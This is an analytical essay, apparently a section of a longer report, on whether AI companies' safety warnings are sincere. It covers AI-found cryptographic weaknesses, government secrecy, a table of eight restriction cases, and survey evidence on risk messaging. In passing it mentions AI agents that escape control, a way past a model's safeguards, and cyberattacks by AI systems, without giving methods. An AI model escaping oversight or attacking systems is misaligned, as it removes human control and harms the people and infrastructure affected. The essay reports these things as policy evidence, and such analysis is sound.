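One product of an unreleased Claude model did become public. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, with machine-checked proofs.

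Most websites have long relied on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST has therefore approved post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which both depend on lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions. To break either standard, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds.

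Anthropic shared its results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the most prominent result as a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind NIST's standards use. The computation the attack requires grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas 2^n growth would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. Making the components bigger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

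The attack is useless in practice for now. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding components while n stays at 256, so the improvement for large n does not apply to them directly. CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten a real system. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

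Anthropic also found no better attack on these systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the case for systems built on unstructured lattices. CIRG asked AI companies to share such failed attacks too, and to say how much effort they had spent, because people have more reason to trust a system when serious attempts to break it have failed.

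A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the panel had to judge what the results meant for banks and browsers. Anthropic chose whom to tell early, which could have produced a panel sympathetic to the company. That matters little here, because any cryptographer can read the published results and redo the panel's estimate.

### The weaknesses nobody would name

Two days after the lattice results came out, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a more serious announcement, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple,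 Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source of the discoveries. In a joint statement that they agreed to publish on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name any algorithm, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to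 disclose and when.

| Who | Finding | Basis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG | Lattice results | Several members saw them two weeks early | Far from breaking NIST's standards, but likely to improve |
| NIST | Lattice results | Its own assessment | Still confident in its post-quantum standards |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Withheld weaknesses | Reports from the companies | Some cryptography in use affected, with no immediate and widespread threat |
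| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Withheld weaknesses | Classified information from the United States | New, valid and about algorithms in use, with no immediate threat |

Britain's confirmation is the most informative. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice results. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". His comments should reassure bank customers, but they leave open the possibility that a well-funded state could use the attack. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

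NIST (2026) was less helpful. It called for a faster transition and a reassessment of how long older encryption would remain adequate, but the confidence it expressed concerned the results Anthropic had reported and the new standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, pointed out that NIST had not identified which of the older standards was at risk or whether the problem involved quantum computers.

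*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the hints that other people offered to fill the gap. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted removed that ordinary computers could attack 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

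These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because cryptographers call a system broken when any attack takes less work than the system was designed to require. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 operations, or roughly 11 trillion years on a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second. A new attack that needed only 2^110 operations would be 262,144 times faster and would excite mathematicians, but it would still take the same machine about 41 million years.

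### How to check a secret

A company can sometimes prove that it has broken a cryptographic system without revealing how. An outsider generates a key pair and publishes only the public key. If the company can then sign a message that should require the secret key, the attack works. Anthropic had done something close to this in July. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview recovered usable signing keys from two public test keys for HAWK-256, a small version of a scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The attack took a few hours on one server, and anyone with the public keys could have checked the result.

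This test doesn't work for an attack that is too slow to finish. The company could instead attack smaller versions of the system while a reviewer measured how quickly the computation required grew with size. It could also show the full proof to a trusted third party who agrees to keep it secret. If the proof is machine-checked, the reviewer can run the checker and then focus on whether the theorem describes the real system.

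The NCSC may have checked the mathematics itself, since it is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, which has the mathematicians to do so. But Whitehouse did not explain how the NCSC had established that the discovery was valid. If it relied on the NSA's assessment, the public has one independent judgement rather than two.

Outsiders also have to take on trust how severe the weaknesses are and that the new standards are safe from them. They cannot check when the companies made their discoveries, because the joint statement contained no cryptographic hashes like those Anthropic published for the flaws Mythos found. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke, so any critics among them might stay silent.

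Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have invented the problem outright, because they compete fiercely and neither has much reason to vouch for the other's false alarm. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for show. Judging by that schedule, they probably consider the problem serious but not urgent enough to justify an emergency shutdown.

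### Telling one government first

Security researchers normally tell a software maker about a flaw in private and allow time for a fix. When the flaw is in the mathematics of an algorithm, no single company can fix it, and replacing the algorithm in browsers, banks and power stations takes years. A government can coordinate that work better than an AI company can, and the US government has particular reach because so many of the largest cloud and software companies are American. Secrecy also allows more time for the replacement, because once attackers know which algorithm is weak, they can use their own AI models to attack it.

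The NSA's roles conflict here because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A practical attack would let it read more of other countries' traffic until they replaced the affected encryption. It could also decrypt messages it had recorded years earlier, which no upgrade can protect. Soghoian asked whether the agency had known of the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but he considers it biased towards secrecy.

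The public warning suggests that the NSA did not mainly want to exploit the weaknesses, because it can no longer read the communications of organisations that upgrade. Still, the agency may get a more lasting advantage from the rules it was reportedly considering for future research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, described rules that would give the agency a "first look" at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. On 8 December the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

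Altman thought the government was right to decide how companies conducted this research and who saw the results, and called encryption a special case. Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do whatever research Americans could not. The pause had reportedly delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field. MiniMax's claims for M4, if true, strengthen Soghoian's objection.

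Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have an interest in this argument because they want to continue the research, but Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that independent experts made it too. The argument is stronger for mathematics than for most technologies because a foreign team needs no American parts to find the same theorem. American officials drew a different lesson from the discoveries, calling American leadership in AI "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure" in their announcement.

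Other governments' positions depend on how much Washington tells them. Britain received classified information and could decide for itself how worried to be. It kept its existing timetable, which says organisations should replace encryption in their most important systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. A government without access to the classified information has to plan an expensive upgrade on the advice of a foreign intelligence agency, and is told to adopt an American standard. CIRG's published review helps with the reliance on an American standard, because any country's cryptographers can check the review's reasoning.

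One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified in a way that would bar them from seeing it. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions if the government required clearances.

China's national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. Details of the attack remain secret, but if Valsorda's inference is correct and the attack works on such curves in general, Chinese systems have the same weakness, and the NSA learned of it before Beijing did.

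## What the cases share and where they differ

The withheld cryptography findings bring the number of cases to eight. In the table, the claimant is whoever gave safety as a reason. Some rows have both a company and a government as claimants.

| Case | Was the danger confirmed? | By whom? | What did the claimant pay? | What did it gain? | Did conduct match words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the first Claude and GPT-4, 2019–2023 | GPT-2: only in part. Claude: a race did follow ChatGPT | University researchers, for GPT-2 | Almost nothing for GPT-2 or GPT-4; early consumer business for Claude | Publicity, trust, protection from imitators | Mostly |
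| Safety policies loosened, 2025–2026 | Untested: no company has shown that a pause cost it the lead | Nobody | Criticism and some trust | Freedom to keep up with rivals | Partly: OpenAI still paused some training in August 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes for exploiting flaws, less clearly for finding them | Britain's AI Security Institute, Epoch AI | Some public sales, perhaps few | Publicity, eager customers, a hearing in Washington | Partly: a filtered public version followed in two months |
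| Pentagon dispute and Fable 5 order, 2026 | A way past Fable's safeguards existed, but its seriousness is disputed | Amazon researchers, government testers | Anthropic: a contract worth up to $200 million, and a damaging label | Anthropic: evidence that it keeps its word. Government: early access to models | Anthropic: yes. Government: it lifted the order after one new filter |
| Campaign against distillation, 2025–2026 | Kimi K3 was well behind in hacking; the extent of distillation is unproven | British and American testers, for K3 only | Anthropic: a week of hostile coverage | Tighter chip rules | Mostly: Anthropic opposed a ban that would have helped its sales |
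| Call to slow the frontier, 2026 | Yes for agents that escape; uncertain for self-accelerating research | METR, Redwood Research | Access for evaluators, some delays | Influence over proposed laws, perhaps lower training bills | Partly: delays, but also a stronger model in November |
| Chinese restrictions, 2026 | Mostly unconfirmed | Concordia AI, for one DeepSeek model | Users who wanted the weights | Sales of hosted models, bargaining power for Beijing | Too early to tell |
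| Cryptography findings, 2026 | Yes, but not how serious it is | Britain's NCSC; CIRG for the lattice results | Early upgrades and, reportedly, paused research | Standing with Washington | So far, yes |

Every claimant gained something, so asking who benefits cannot separate honest warnings from cynical ones. Claimants differed far more in what they gave up. Outsiders confirmed what models could do much more often than they confirmed the harm that claimants predicted. This is partly unavoidable, because a restriction that prevents a disaster also prevents the evidence that would have confirmed the prediction.

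### Patterns and exceptions

Rivals tend to belittle a restriction and then adopt one of their own. The Allen Institute for AI did this over GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI did it over Mythos in 2026. Such reversals suggest the original reason for the restriction was at least partly sound, since the rivals changed course once they had the same ability and problem. But they may also have noticed that restricted models attract customers. Moonshot is an exception, because it published Kimi K3's weights within days of warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about powerful open models.

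Claims usually become more credible when outsiders can test them, as British testers did with Mythos. Hardly anyone could examine the cryptographic weaknesses, but people had good reason to believe they were real because two competitors and a British agency vouched for them. Testing doesn't always settle a dispute either. Government agencies approved Fable 5 before its launch, but the government shut it down three days later.

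People use the threat from China to support opposite demands. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in 2025 that America should "outrace them in innovation" instead of adopting European-style rules. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case earlier in an essay against AI safety regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI cited China when it sought relief from state laws, and Dario Amodei cited China when he asked for stricter chip controls. Either measure would protect the American lead if it worked as promised, so a legislator cannot choose between them based on the threat alone. Amodei also asked for compulsory tests of American models, so not everyone who invokes China wants fewer rules at home.

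Governments have acted on company warnings mostly when the warnings suited aims they already had. The US Commerce Department blocked foreigners' access to an American model, the NSA reportedly sought a first look at cryptographic research, and China's commerce ministry drafted controls that would also keep Chinese technology in the country. Other warnings led to no action. President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, and his administration backed away from banning Chinese open models after American businesses objected.

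### What a gain proves

A company can benefit from a sincere safety warning, though critics often treat the benefit as proof of insincerity. Suppose that 60 of every 100 warnings are sincere, and that all 40 insincere ones benefit the company, which would otherwise have no reason to issue them. If 80 per cent of the sincere warnings also benefit the company, then 48 sincere and 40 insincere warnings benefit it. Learning that a company benefited should therefore lower an observer's estimate of the chance that its warning was sincere only from 60 to about 55 per cent. If only 20 per cent of sincere warnings benefited the company, the estimate would fall to 23 per cent.

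The critics' argument thus depends on how often honest warnings benefit the companies that give them, which nobody has measured. In the eight cases, they often seem to. Even Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which is the most likely to have been sincere, improved its reputation with some customers. But these are famous cases, and warnings that brought a company attention are more likely to become famous.

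Knowing that a safety claim is sincere helps even less in deciding what to do. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, but argues that presenting it as a contest with China makes conflict more likely. People with the same fear can disagree about the remedy because it also depends on other facts, such as whom a rule covers and how other countries respond. The officials who ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users may have sincerely feared hackers, but their order did not cover American criminals. OpenAI probably believed its warning about GPT-2 but probably overestimated the danger.

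### Do warnings about catastrophe change minds?

Critics often complain that when companies warn of extinction, they distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not tone.

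The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
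| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about 7 per cent of the length of the scale. The only hint of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

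The experiments are good evidence that such warnings do not distract individual readers, at least after a single reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the warnings might still affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Those effects matter more here, because frontier developers aim many of their warnings at officials. The experiments varied the subject of the headlines, not the source of the warning, so they cannot show whether people discount a warning from a company that profits from it.

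Warnings of catastrophe may also be a poor way to rouse the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaigning and communications organisations and were looking for messages that work, so they had a reason to be realistic. The study predates the Hugging Face attack, and the ranking may have changed since. Still, the result counts against the idea that developers talk about extinction because it is the easiest way to win over voters, though such talk might work much better on a few security officials.

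### Do messages about China change minds?

The closest experiment on China, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, dates from 2019. Researchers told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning and randomly assigned some of them to read a short news article. One version quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third used Stephen Hawking's appeal to common humanity to make a similar point.

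Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead of China and Hawking's article had little effect. Hawking's article also mentioned the risk of war, so the result may depend on the messenger or the wording. Support for investment and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, which means many people saw no conflict between them.

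That experiment covered military spending and cooperation, not rules for AI companies. No randomised test appears to have measured whether "race with China" messages reduce support for regulating those companies. This is a serious gap because companies and politicians have used the message for that purpose.

Research on antitrust law offers a partial substitute. *International Economic Relations and American Support for Antitrust Policy* reports a survey experiment in which Americans were especially worried about disadvantaging American firms against foreign ones. When the law would target foreign firms, support rose among highly nationalistic people and fell among the least nationalistic. If AI is similar, the China argument should work best against rules that bind only American developers, and might increase support for rules that also bind Chinese ones.

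Polls can measure what people think now, but not whether a message changed their minds. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October 2026, about eight in ten American adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In an April survey, most voters who were forced to choose preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. That survey, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, also found Republicans more opposed to regulation than other voters.

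Other polls suggest more support for the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. These findings are compatible with support for strict rules, since someone can want both those rules and American leadership.

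The sponsor's interests and the wording of the question matter as much in these polls as in company statements. America's New Majority Project, a political polling project, found that a plurality of respondents considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that the threat can soften support for restrictions, but one question without a comparison group cannot show that. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The question didn't mention any drawback, so respondents had little reason to oppose the switch.

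### Distrust of the messenger

Most Americans don't trust the people who issue these warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3 per cent had a lot. It also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47 per cent both distrust the leaders and share the concern.

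Distrust of the companies has therefore not made most people dismiss the danger. But Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, so its figures don't show whether people believe a specific warning, such as the one about Mythos. A person could also distrust Altman or Amodei for building the technology at all, and take their warnings as an admission that it is dangerous.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar evidence from a seven-country survey. People who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. Supporters of regulation may care much more about the risk than about who described it.

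### What strategic use puts at risk

The familiar worry is that if companies exaggerate dangers, officials may ignore their warnings about real ones. *Big bang, low bar* responds to commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, who want to set existential risk aside. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously.

In a simple example, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $10 million test would reveal the danger in time to prevent it. The test is worth running if the chance of disaster is above one in 10,000. If past false alarms reduce an official's estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the test is still clearly worth running, but a $5 billion precautionary ban is no longer justified. Exaggeration by companies should therefore make governments slower to impose expensive measures, but no slower to run inexpensive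 tests.

None of the eight cases clearly shows that disbelieving a developer's safety claims caused harm. Gary Marcus cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt Mythos, but British testers could see for themselves what Mythos did. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It* argues instead that leading companies compared AI to nuclear weapons to make it seem powerful, and that too many people believed them. According to the paper, this damaged trust in the whole field and made harmful laws more likely.

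The damage from rules that entrench incumbents is hard to see, because a start-up that never forms leaves no record. None of the cases includes a law that has clearly driven out a competitor, though the informal American approval system of summer 2026 comes closest. Anthropic could send a technical team to Washington for a weekend, and Altman could discuss a launch with the Commerce Secretary. A small developer with a comparable model might have had neither option.

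Chinese leaders also hear the talk of a race. Werner argues that if they believed American companies' claim to Washington that the leader in AI will gain a permanent advantage, they would have reason to catch up at any cost. They might instead try to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, in the extreme case by moving against Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, even if it is not racing now.

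Part of Werner's argument is out of date. In 2024 Werner put China about a year behind, but by December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. The narrower gap gives Chinese leaders less reason to fear permanent exclusion and American officials more reason to see a race. The two governments remain suspicious of each other, but they still moved towards a hotline for AI incidents.

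### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). Their complaint accuses the companies of an "unlawful path to disaster". As evidence, the nonprofits cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

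The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including the recursive self-improvement of AI and the development of superintelligence. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

An executive's warning is evidence that a company knew of a danger, but it is weaker evidence that a particular product is unsafe, because many warnings concern systems that don't exist yet. The Hugging Face attack, which outside investigators documented, should help the plaintiffs more than the warnings do. Even a true warning would not establish that a freeze is the right answer, since an order against five American companies would leave DeepSeek and Moonshot free to continue.

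The suit still puts the defendants in an awkward position, because standing by their warnings strengthens the case against them, while calling the warnings exaggerated supports critics who dismissed them as marketing. Corporate lawyers may conclude that executives should say less. The public would then lose information, and a company that hid a danger would have an advantage in court over one that disclosed it. But silence offers limited protection, since the nonprofits sued Elon Musk's AI company even though few of its employees had signed the July letter on pacing.

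### Testing, criteria and disclosure

Outside testing is the most useful remedy because it can establish whether a danger is real, regardless of the company's motives. It would have helped most with MiniMax's claims about M4 and the accusations of distillation, where the public has little evidence beyond the companies' own statements. Testers need access, time and independent funding, and their reports need to remain informative after the company redacts them. Even perfect testing would not settle whether a model that is good at hacking should go to 12 organisations, to 120 or to everyone.

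That decision would be easier to judge if the company published in advance what triggers a restriction and what ends it. Safety policies already cover the triggers to some extent, but they usually omit the conditions for ending a restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic could have promised to open Mythos once developers had fixed 90 per cent of the serious flaws it had reported, or once a public model matched it in the British tests. Those conditions would have led to very different dates, because GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos within a month, while most of the flaws remained open. Anthropic would have had to choose between them publicly, and outsiders could then have compared Fable's release with the condition it chose.

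Governments need such criteria just as much. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did not explain the concern in detail, so outsiders could not tell what would resolve it. But whoever writes criteria can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Criteria work better when changing them requires advance notice and a public explanation, or when they are set by law.

Disclosing commercial interests is the easiest remedy and the least powerful. A developer that withholds a model could reveal what the model costs to run, how many customers it could serve, and which of the chosen partners are also investors. The cost and capacity figures would have settled much of the argument over whether Anthropic restricted Mythos because it lacked computing power. A developer that asks for a rule could estimate what the rule would cost it and its competitors. Opponents of a restriction,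 such as Nvidia in the debate over open weights, should have the same duty to disclose.

Disclosing interests can mislead if readers assume that having an interest makes a claim false, since nearly everyone in these disputes has one. Disclosure helps mainly by showing what a claimant gave up, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to estimate. It should accompany test results, because readers can't judge whether a model is dangerous just by knowing who profits.
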